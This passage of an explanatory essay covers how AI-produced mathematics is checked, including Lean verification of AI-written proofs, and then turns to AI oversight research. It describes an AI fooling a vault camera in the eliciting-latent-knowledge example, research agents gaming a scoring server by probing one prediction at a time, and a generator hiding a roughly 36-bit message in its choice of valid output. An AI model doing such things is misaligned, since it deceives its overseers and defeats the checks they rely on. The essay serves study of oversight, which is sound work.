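OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, so these three were probably among the unchecked papers. Liu adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen within days.

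Seventeen corrections among 722 papers is a rate of about 2 percent, but that counts only the errors noticed in the first few days. Liu reports that a closer reading by OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints it examined on central problems, such as the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision in all eleven cases, so the papers' results were more reliable than their proofs.

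If a result has a Lean proof, a reader has to examine the statement and the definitions behind it rather than the whole argument. Releasing 400 papers unchecked therefore leaves most of the checking to readers. Buckmaster had made the opposite choice in September. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* notes that he published three results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth, on a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, because Lean had not finished checking it.

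### Repairs and their limits

The surest repair for a numerical test is an exact argument. In the parabola example, rewriting the function as

$$f(x)=\left(x-\tfrac72\right)^2+\left(c-\tfrac{49}{4}\right)$$

settles the matter for every $x$ at once. A square is never negative, so $c=\tfrac{49}{4}$, or 12.25, is enough, and the value at 3.5 shows that nothing smaller will do.

Novikov and colleagues used whole numbers in a similar way, describing AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres by 593 points with whole-number coordinates in 11 dimensions. If no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin, any two lie in directions at least 60 degrees apart, so the spheres don't overlap. The squares of these distances are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding.

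Limiting a search to certain kinds of objects can also make a finite test complete. In one of AlphaEvolve's autocorrelation problems, the goal is to find a function whose overlap with shifted, mirrored copies of itself has the smallest possible peak. If the function has steps of equal width, the graph of the overlap is made of straight segments that meet at evenly spaced shifts. The peak must occur where two segments meet, so testing those shifts is enough to find it.

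Many conditions have no such shortcut, but an evaluator can still be made safe by requiring a margin. The slope of the parabola never exceeds 13 in size between 0 and 10. With test points 0.01 apart, every $x$ is within 0.005 of a tested one, so the function can fall at most $13\times0.005=0.065$ below a tested value. An evaluator that requires at least 0.065 at every test point will never accept a function that dips below zero. It will also reject some correct answers, since the lowest $c$ it accepts is 12.315. Spacing the points 0.001 apart lowers that to 12.2565 but takes ten times as much computation.

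Computing time is also the reason for using two checks in sequence. Nagda and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to search for small structures that prove certain problems hard to solve even approximately. Checking one structure by brute force could take time that grew exponentially with its size, so they also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program, by as much as 10,000 times. Because an evolved checker might contain errors that the search could exploit, they tested the final structures again with the original brute-force program, and the theorems depend only on that second test. This works when there is enough computing time to run the slow check at least once. It catches only candidates that the fast check wrongly accepted, because the slow check is never run on those the fast check rejected.

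For Lean proofs, a tool called Comparator performs a similar second check. It takes a trusted file containing only the statement and checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Anthropic used it in August on a Lean version of Claude's proof that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's relevant zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* includes instructions for running it on the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither Comparator nor additional kernels can check whether the trusted file states the intended theorem correctly.

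Reviewing the formal statements matters most before the proving starts. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean, in which one agent only compares each formal theorem with the original. It looks for differences in assumptions, definitions and conclusions, and it cannot edit the file, so it has to report any mismatch. Other agents begin the proofs only when it finds no more problems. The system formalized seven theorems from two papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. The reviewer is a language model, however, so what Lean's strict check establishes about the original theorems depends on a much weaker check of the statements.

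Tests can strengthen the review. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* asks anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that the new version has no trivial proof or disproof. AlphaProof Nexus similarly required each formal definition of a number sequence to produce the correct opening terms. Such tests catch gross errors, but a statement can pass them and still be subtly wrong.

This review is now a larger share of the work because proofs take so much less human effort to produce. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* bases its estimate on an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have needed about 133,000 hours of human work. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours, though on a great deal of hardware.

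Reading a statement has not sped up nearly as much, and some statements cannot yet be written formally. A faithful version of the Hodge conjecture needs several basic constructions that Mathlib still lacks, so there is not yet a correct statement for a machine to prove or a person to review.

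## Can people understand what the searches find?

Passing a check assures people that a result is true. They may also want an object they can use in other work, or an explanation of why the result holds, and they can sometimes get these from the search's output, though not from the check. Lu built on the 512 vectors that FunSearch found, and mathematicians who read the code FunSearch evolved for admissible sets noticed a symmetry that led them to larger sets. But by late 2026, AI systems were also writing proofs far too long for anyone to read.

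### The missing Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. This one has order 4, meaning four rows:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. After 2005, the smallest such order without a known example was 668. On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced matrices for 668 and the eleven other orders below 2,000 that had no known example, as Liu recounts.

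Checking one takes a single matrix product. A computer multiplies $H$ by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped, and tests whether

$$HH^{\mathsf T}=nI,$$

where $n$ is the order and $I$ is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each entry off the diagonal equals the number of matches between two rows minus the number of mismatches, so it is zero exactly when the rows match in half of their positions. For order 668 there are 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications by 1 or −1. A laptop can do that in a second or so.

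People can also use the matrix without knowing how it was found. Four copies arranged in a square, with every sign in one copy reversed, form a Hadamard matrix of twice the order, and repeating this gives matrices of order 1,336, 2,672 and so on. But finding the matrix does not explain why one of order 668 should exist, and the general conjecture remains open. Explaining the matrices took separate work by four other mathematicians, Egan, Kotsireas, London and Ó Catháin, who later analysed their structure.

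### Readable programs and unreadable searches

How much people can learn from AlphaEvolve's code depends on what they ask it to evolve. A program evolved in generalizer mode has to build the object for any size, so its code contains the pattern. But in search mode the program only looks for a good object, and its code may contain nothing about that object. Someone who read the program that found the 48-multiplication method, for instance, would not learn why 48 multiplications are enough.

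*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* used search mode whenever the goal was a good construction and it did not matter whether the program was interpretable. Requiring short, readable code would have ruled out constructions that have no short description.

Both modes have nevertheless led to mathematics that people wrote up themselves. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction for the Nikodym problem that inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team. In search mode, its work on the arithmetic Kakeya problem led to a second paper by Tao. In its simplest form, this problem is to find how many different values $a-b$ can take in a finite set of number pairs $(a,b)$ when $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ each take few different values. The evolved programs were hard to interpret, but people could analyze the constructions they found, so a search can lead to an explanation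 even when its programs are unreadable.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Large formal proofs are much harder to study than a table of numbers. In August 2026 Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, is 129 pages long. The Lean version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed it in 11 days.

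Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of linked theorem statements to show each agent what to prove next. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. According to Anthropic, people wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics.

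Lean accepted the proof using only its three standard axioms, and Comparator confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, then checked it himself. He recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he refused to make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. He put the code in a sandbox because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

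He also looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found that they defined a convenience tactic.

Buzzard concludes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the Lean version of the theorem's proof. He was already 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, and the Lean version follows an exposition from 1995. The added assurance was worth little, because hardly anyone doubted the proof.

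He did learn that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days. He expects this to matter more in newer work, where papers sometimes rely on results "known to the experts" that may never have appeared in print. He is especially uneasy about the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. Machines could show which of its arguments are incomplete.

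The formalization did not finish Buzzard's own project. His grant, £1 million over five years, also requires him to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create an interactive document for exploring a more modern proof. Anthropic has published a written walk-through of its version and says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand.

It is less clear how easily others can use the code. Buzzard told Anthropic that such formalizations are now robust enough to build on. But The Next Web reports that none of the 13 million lines can currently enter Mathlib, because the library does not accept reviews by AI and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code. Mathlib already had about 3,000 proposed changes open. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour a large, coordinated effort but warn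 that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

People had understood Wiles's proof for three decades before Claude translated it, but the Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to translate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released his proof of the hypothesis as Lean code with a four-page note. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the code's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written.

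*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code fills 175,187 files and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version, which ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom said this length surprised him more than the claim did.

Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. They worked through four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging Lean code written by AI:

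- Is the formal statement the intended one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical files of the raw proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted.

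Several kernels, written in different programming languages, then checked the raw proof. The proof file contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the Lean sources could interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. This addresses much of the worry about bugs in Lean's kernel. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), says that con-leche checked the 61.6-gigabyte file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, while a kernel called nanoda took almost 28 minutes.

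On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Maier writes that some slower checks were still running the next morning, but none had rejected it.

Mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption. Volunteers have also combined the new proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number $n>5040$,

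$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\ln\ln n.$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, just above the bound of about 19,237. No larger number exceeds its bound, and Lean can confirm this even though nobody can yet explain the whole argument.

### What people can explain so far

Alpöge's note gives the starting point. His argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. It counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them with high multiplicity, in the sense that $(x-1)^3$ is zero three times at $x=1$. A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ zeros, counted with multiplicity. If each of $N$ solutions counts $m$ times, then

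$$N\le \frac{d}{m},$$

so a high multiplicity relative to the degree gives a tight bound.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. In Maier's account, the decisive idea was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn highly symmetric functions on one group into highly symmetric functions on another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to one million would need on the order of 1,000 lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea. He also writes that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, expects others to simplify it greatly, and plans a proper write-up.

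Volunteers have begun to map the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* draws every file as a rectangle and uses a volunteer's outline to show where each step of Alpöge's timeline seems to appear. It marks some of these matches as weak. It also labels files by field of mathematics, but its classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. The map can help a specialist find the right files, but someone still has to work out what the files mean.

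In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador uses automatic text analysis to compare how many fields different proofs draw on. He likens Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. He adds that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics, but warns that he is not a mathematician himself. The comparison with brute force is premature, because a count of fields measures how widely a proof ranges and can't establish whether, for example, the chain of theta lifts is a deep idea.

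Specialists are starting to explain the proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk on it that Thorne, a number theorist, gave to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December.

### Is a proof enough if nobody understands it?

Mathematicians had a similar argument over the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite number of cases and had a computer check them. Liu recalls the long debate that followed over whether a proof that no human can survey counts as a proof. Mathematicians have since formalized the theorem, which removed most of the reason to doubt the computer's work but did not make the cases more illuminating.

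Appel and Haken's proof is only a partial precedent, because they devised the strategy themselves and could explain why checking those cases was enough. With the Riemann hypothesis, no single person can currently explain either the strategy or the details.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They point out that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. If people still value such proofs, it can't be because they include every logical step.

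Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a narrower objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, most mathematicians do not know Fermat's Last Theorem either, since they rely on the few who have studied its proof. Lean is an unusual authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its check. When the Riemann proof appeared, however, it had no comparable group of experts who could answer questions about it.

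Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, instead wants mathematics to be consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. In his view, a proof that several kernels accept serves that purpose whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. His proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, depended on extensive computer calculations, and he later led the work to formalize it.

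This dispute is partly about the word "proof". Someone can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still want to reserve that word for an argument people can follow. Few people on either side think an explanation is unnecessary. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

People disagree more sharply about what mathematicians should value and reward. Liu ranks those who understand an AI-assisted solution and help others understand it above those who obtained it, and both far above those who built the tools. Others reject the tools altogether. One mathematician argued for total opposition in August, and an Association for Human Mathematics followed in September. Buzzard writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he is extremely excited about the field's future, but that many of his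 colleagues seem to be grieving.

An explanation could also help extend the proof. Alpöge's Lean code covers the Riemann zeta function and a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but number theorists want the same result for much broader families. The kernels can confirm that every step works for the functions in the code. To extend the proof, a person or another AI system has to work out which steps would also work for other functions.

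## When can checking outputs replace asking what a model knows?

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem without knowing what Claude understood when it wrote the proof. In much other work, people cannot check an AI system's output as thoroughly as a proof, and the system may have information that would make them reject it. One response is to try to get the system to report that information. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, used a story about a diamond to explain why this is hard.

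### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a diamond in a vault with a camera and many security devices. An AI system operates the devices because they are too complicated for the owner to operate. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

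Some of these sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or interfere with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage looks equally good either way. But the predictor could hardly get the footage right without accounting for the interference, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. If the owner could elicit this latent knowledge, they could reject the plan. Extra cameras would make interference harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on having more sensors than the system can fool.

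The owner could train another part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal calculations. The owner would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer honestly in harder ones.

But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's own model of the vault and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

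| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door stays locked | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can supply correct answers only for the first two situations, where the reporters agree. If the training answers contain a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake.

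Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. A trusted operator could interfere with the vault and then label what really happened. Suppose people could find 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might give the predictor new knowledge more easily than science can give it to people.

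*ELK prize results*, ARC's report on a contest for solutions, describes an idea that uses two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters that respond to what is actually happening. This would count against the simplest human simulator, but a reporter might also earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

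Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the difficulty into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model itself considers most likely. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $o$ is what the model observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_{\text{model}}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ P_{\text{model}}(Y=y'\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer } y'.$$

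An evaluator who can't see $Y$ can only reward answers that match their own best guess. Suppose this guess is always right during training but would be wrong in some later situation. An honest model and a model that imitates the evaluator then earn the same reward, so a training method that judges models only by their behaviour may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward imitates the evaluator.

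Their example is a model trained to label code as correct or incorrect. An engineer might label all the training code correctly but mislabel other code that has a very subtle bug. The model could then fit the training labels equally well by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would think.

The theorem does not give the probability that training produces an imitator. It assumes that training does not favour one model over another that performs equally well, but real training may reach one of them more easily. Experiments are needed to determine which.

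### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran such experiments at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, so they let a small model stand in for the people and a large one for the more capable model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure the best it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

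$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student 70 percent, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would recover none of it. The hope is that the student already learned how to do the task in pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do.

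The models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest teacher, up from about 25% |
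| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Higher when a chain of models of increasing size teach one another |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | About 30–40%, partly by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. Burns and colleagues also found that training on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activations. A simple classifier using these activations got 72 percent of answers right before the student was trained on the weak labels and 78 percent afterwards, compared with 82 percent for a model fully trained on correct answers. This fits the idea that the labels bring out something the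 student already has.

Students copied some of their teachers' errors, and longer training often made this worse. But larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, which is mildly encouraging about the human simulator. Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may be too easy in this respect, because future models will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, whereas these students had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes.

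They also warn that the student models had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, because people write about such things. A model might instead gain knowledge beyond human ability through reinforcement learning. It would never have seen anyone express that knowledge, which might make it harder to elicit. There is some evidence against this concern from one small experiment, in which an image model pretrained without any labels did much better than the older, weaker model that taught it.

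All of this concerns knowledge that the student already has. Checking an output does not require the model to have known it beforehand. It worked for FunSearch's 512 vectors, which Codey probably did not know.

### What later experiments add

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with hundreds of copies of models from two open families, saved at different points in pretraining. Early copies failed to beat their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar result for a small, idealized network. If pretraining has narrowed down where a useful feature lies, the network can find it from a weak teacher's labels without destroying what it has learned about other tasks.

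But the teacher may also contribute knowledge of its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from their teachers'. We therefore can't tell from a high PGR how much of the improvement came from what the student already knew.

Another way to improve the results is to discard bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor trained to recognize from the teacher's internal activations which labels are probably right. Students trained only on those labels did almost as well as students trained on correct answers.

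The highest score came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a weak teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap after seven days. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 94 percent on a mathematics dataset and 47 percent on a coding dataset, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

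The agents had help that people supervising a superhuman model would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned the PGR. They found a way to elicit knowledge through a generate-and-check loop that depended on answers somebody already had. Some agents even extracted answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

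On the coding task, the student had to judge whether programs were correct. Agents found another shortcut here by writing tests for the programs, running them and using the results as labels, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. Wen and colleagues rightly treated this as cheating because they were studying supervision. But if the only goal is to find out whether a program works, running it is the obvious thing to do.

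### The case for checking instead

The agents' shortcut suggests a general argument. People need not know what a model believes about an output if three conditions hold:

- Testability: they can state the property they want as a test.
- Robustness: the test still works when a generator is optimized to pass it.
- Sufficiency: passing the test is all that safe use of the output requires.

If all three premises are true, an output that passes is safe to use whether the model was honest, mistaken or trying to deceive. The argument is valid, so its usefulness depends on how often the premises are true.

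| Output | Testability | Robustness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap set | Yes | Yes, because the test covers every pair of vectors | Yes, for use in mathematics |
| A bin-packing rule | For given lists of items, but not for all future ones | Only on lists that played no part in the search | Often, if the number of bins is all that matters |
| A Lean proof | Yes, if people can state the theorem correctly in Lean | Yes, apart from possible bugs in the kernel | For relying on the theorem, but not for understanding it |
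| A plan for the vault | Only through what the sensors show | No | No |

A cap set meets all three conditions because the file contains everything relevant to the property. Once the checking program has read all 512 vectors and confirmed that no three of them sum to zero, no hidden fact about the vectors could change that result.

A packing rule is different because people want it to work on items that have not arrived yet. They can check each finished packing. If 120 items total 7,100 units and each bin holds 150, every packing needs at least 48 bins, because 47 bins hold only 7,050 units. A packing that uses 50 is therefore at most two bins worse than the best. But people have to choose the rule before they can make this check. Scores on fresh lists are weaker evidence, and they get weaker each time someone uses them to choose between rules. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions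 had turned their test set into a validation set, which guides the choice of method and so no longer gives an independent test.

Once people have settled on the right formal statement, whether a Lean proof is enough depends on what it is for. It is enough for an engineer who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but not for a number theorist who wants to extend the proof.

The vault example fails first on robustness. "The diamond is in the vault" is a clear statement, but the owner can test a plan only by looking at predicted footage. The system chooses plans whose footage looks good, so its search rewards tampering with the camera, just as a search in mathematics can reward exploiting the evaluator. Examining the diamond in person is a much better test, but it happens only after the system has carried out the plan. Even a perfect test for the diamond would not make a plan safe, since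 the system might protect the diamond by locking a guard in the vault.

A language model used as a judge can also fail on robustness, for a reason unrelated to its intelligence. Goel and colleagues found that such judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model had been more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. It got 51 percent right, while the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. They also found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A judge may therefore be least likely to catch the errors that its generator makes.

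### A supervisor that can be much weaker

Where checking outputs can replace asking what a model knows, it solves the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor, which weak-to-strong training only eases. A teacher that is right 60 percent of the time passes on some of its errors, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the weak model itself as one of the main limits on what the student can achieve. A program that can only check cap sets can supervise a generator of any ability, because whether 512 vectors form a cap set doesn't depend on how capable the generator is.

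When the evaluator has an exact test, the generator's honesty also doesn't matter. Friedl and colleagues' theorem concerns models that answer questions about things their evaluator can't see. An exact test lets the evaluator see everything the question depends on, so the evaluator and the honest model never disagree. A human simulator would therefore be harmless, because its answers would also be correct.

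A weak checker may be slow to find answers, or unable to find any, but it must not accept wrong ones. A tired engineer reviewing code is weak in the harmful sense, since they may approve faulty code. The tests that Wen and colleagues' agents wrote are in between, because a program that fails a correct test is certainly faulty, but one that passes may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

### Soundness without completeness

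A check is sound if everything it accepts has the desired property, and complete if it accepts everything that has it. The argument for checking depends on soundness but not on completeness, which people usually have to do without for hard problems. In the parabola example, the evaluator that required a safety margin was sound but incomplete, because it rejected some correct answers.

Lean's kernel is sound if it has no bugs and its axioms are consistent, but a search for proofs it accepts can miss true statements. AlphaProof Nexus's failure on most of the Erdős statements, for example, does not show that any of them is false. A model might also have strong evidence for a conjecture without having a proof. People who accept only proofs lose that evidence, which a good mathematician would want to hear.

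The vault's owner could allow only plans that people can follow from beginning to end. This check might well be sound, but it would also reject complicated plans that would have stopped a sophisticated thief. Christiano and colleagues worry that this kind of restraint would not last, because if systems with incomprehensible plans work much better, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them. An incomplete check therefore loses the value of all the good outputs it rejects. That loss is small when another search costs a few dollars and large when a competitor does without the check.

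### What a valid output leaves out

Even a perfect check covers only the output the generator submits. Suppose a company asks a model to find security flaws in its software, and the model returns five, each with a small program that exploits it. Engineers can run the programs to confirm all five, but they cannot tell from this whether the model also found a sixth and did not report it, because nothing certifies that the list is complete.

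A valid output also doesn't reveal why the generator chose it. The 512 vectors remain a cap set if someone reorders the eight positions, swaps 1 and 2 throughout any position, or adds the same vector to all of them modulo 3. These changes can be combined in

$$8!\times 2^8\times 3^8 = 67{,}722{,}117{,}120$$

ways, although some of them produce the same set. The checker accepts every version. A generator that could choose freely among them could use its choice to encode a message of up to about 36 bits, enough for seven letters. Nobody has reason to suspect this of Codey, and it would not matter to a mathematician. In software, where a thousand different programs can pass the same tests, the choice matters more, because one of them may be easier to attack in a way that the tests do not cover.

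Testing a program's answers may also miss side effects, such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere. This is why Buzzard ran Claude's Lean code in a sandbox. Such isolation can make checking the output sufficient again for a proof or a cap set, because people want only the data. It does not help with a plan for the vault, or with any other action meant to change the world.

### Asking and checking together

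A defender of elicitation can therefore reply that it could reveal things people did not think to test, such as a sixth security flaw or a trick with the camera, whereas checking only shows whether an output has a property they thought to test. The cap set example does not count against this reply. The argument for checking applies to particular outputs and their uses, and does not make elicitation unnecessary in general.

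There is also growing evidence that models have knowledge to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which internal activations helped predict whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. It proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, conditioning it on that quality, and then having it answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available to write training examples, so the labels again cannot test whether the model generalizes to that case.

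Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only training based on judgements of a model's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that read the model's internal activations. *MechELK* (2026), for instance, proposes to locate the internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, measure how much they affect the model's answers, and then use them to extract that knowledge. Such methods need evidence that the features represent what researchers think they represent.

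Researchers can get that evidence by planting the knowledge themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents three families of models, each trained to conceal one thing when asked directly: a secret word such as "gold", an instruction the model follows, or the user's gender. Because the researchers planted the secrets, they can check whether a method recovers them. Planted secrets are therefore good for comparing methods, but a method that recovers them may still fail on knowledge that a model acquired by itself and that nobody can look up.

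Elicitation can also give people something to check. Even an unreliable report is useful if it points to evidence people can examine for themselves. If the report is that the camera is showing a recording, the owner can send someone into the vault before approving the plan. But the owner has to decide whether to believe a report that the camera is working properly.

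## What can checking outputs not settle?

One way to avoid having to believe an AI system is to accept only proofs from it. People worried about dangerous AI discussed this idea long before any system could prove difficult theorems.

### A system that may only prove theorems

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the idea as a conversation between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this would be safe. Alice suggests sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon and receiving its answers by radio. Bob replies that a system much cleverer than people might manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice keeps restricting what the AI may send until it can send only proofs of theorems people chose beforehand, using the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1,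 and thermite then destroys the verifier.

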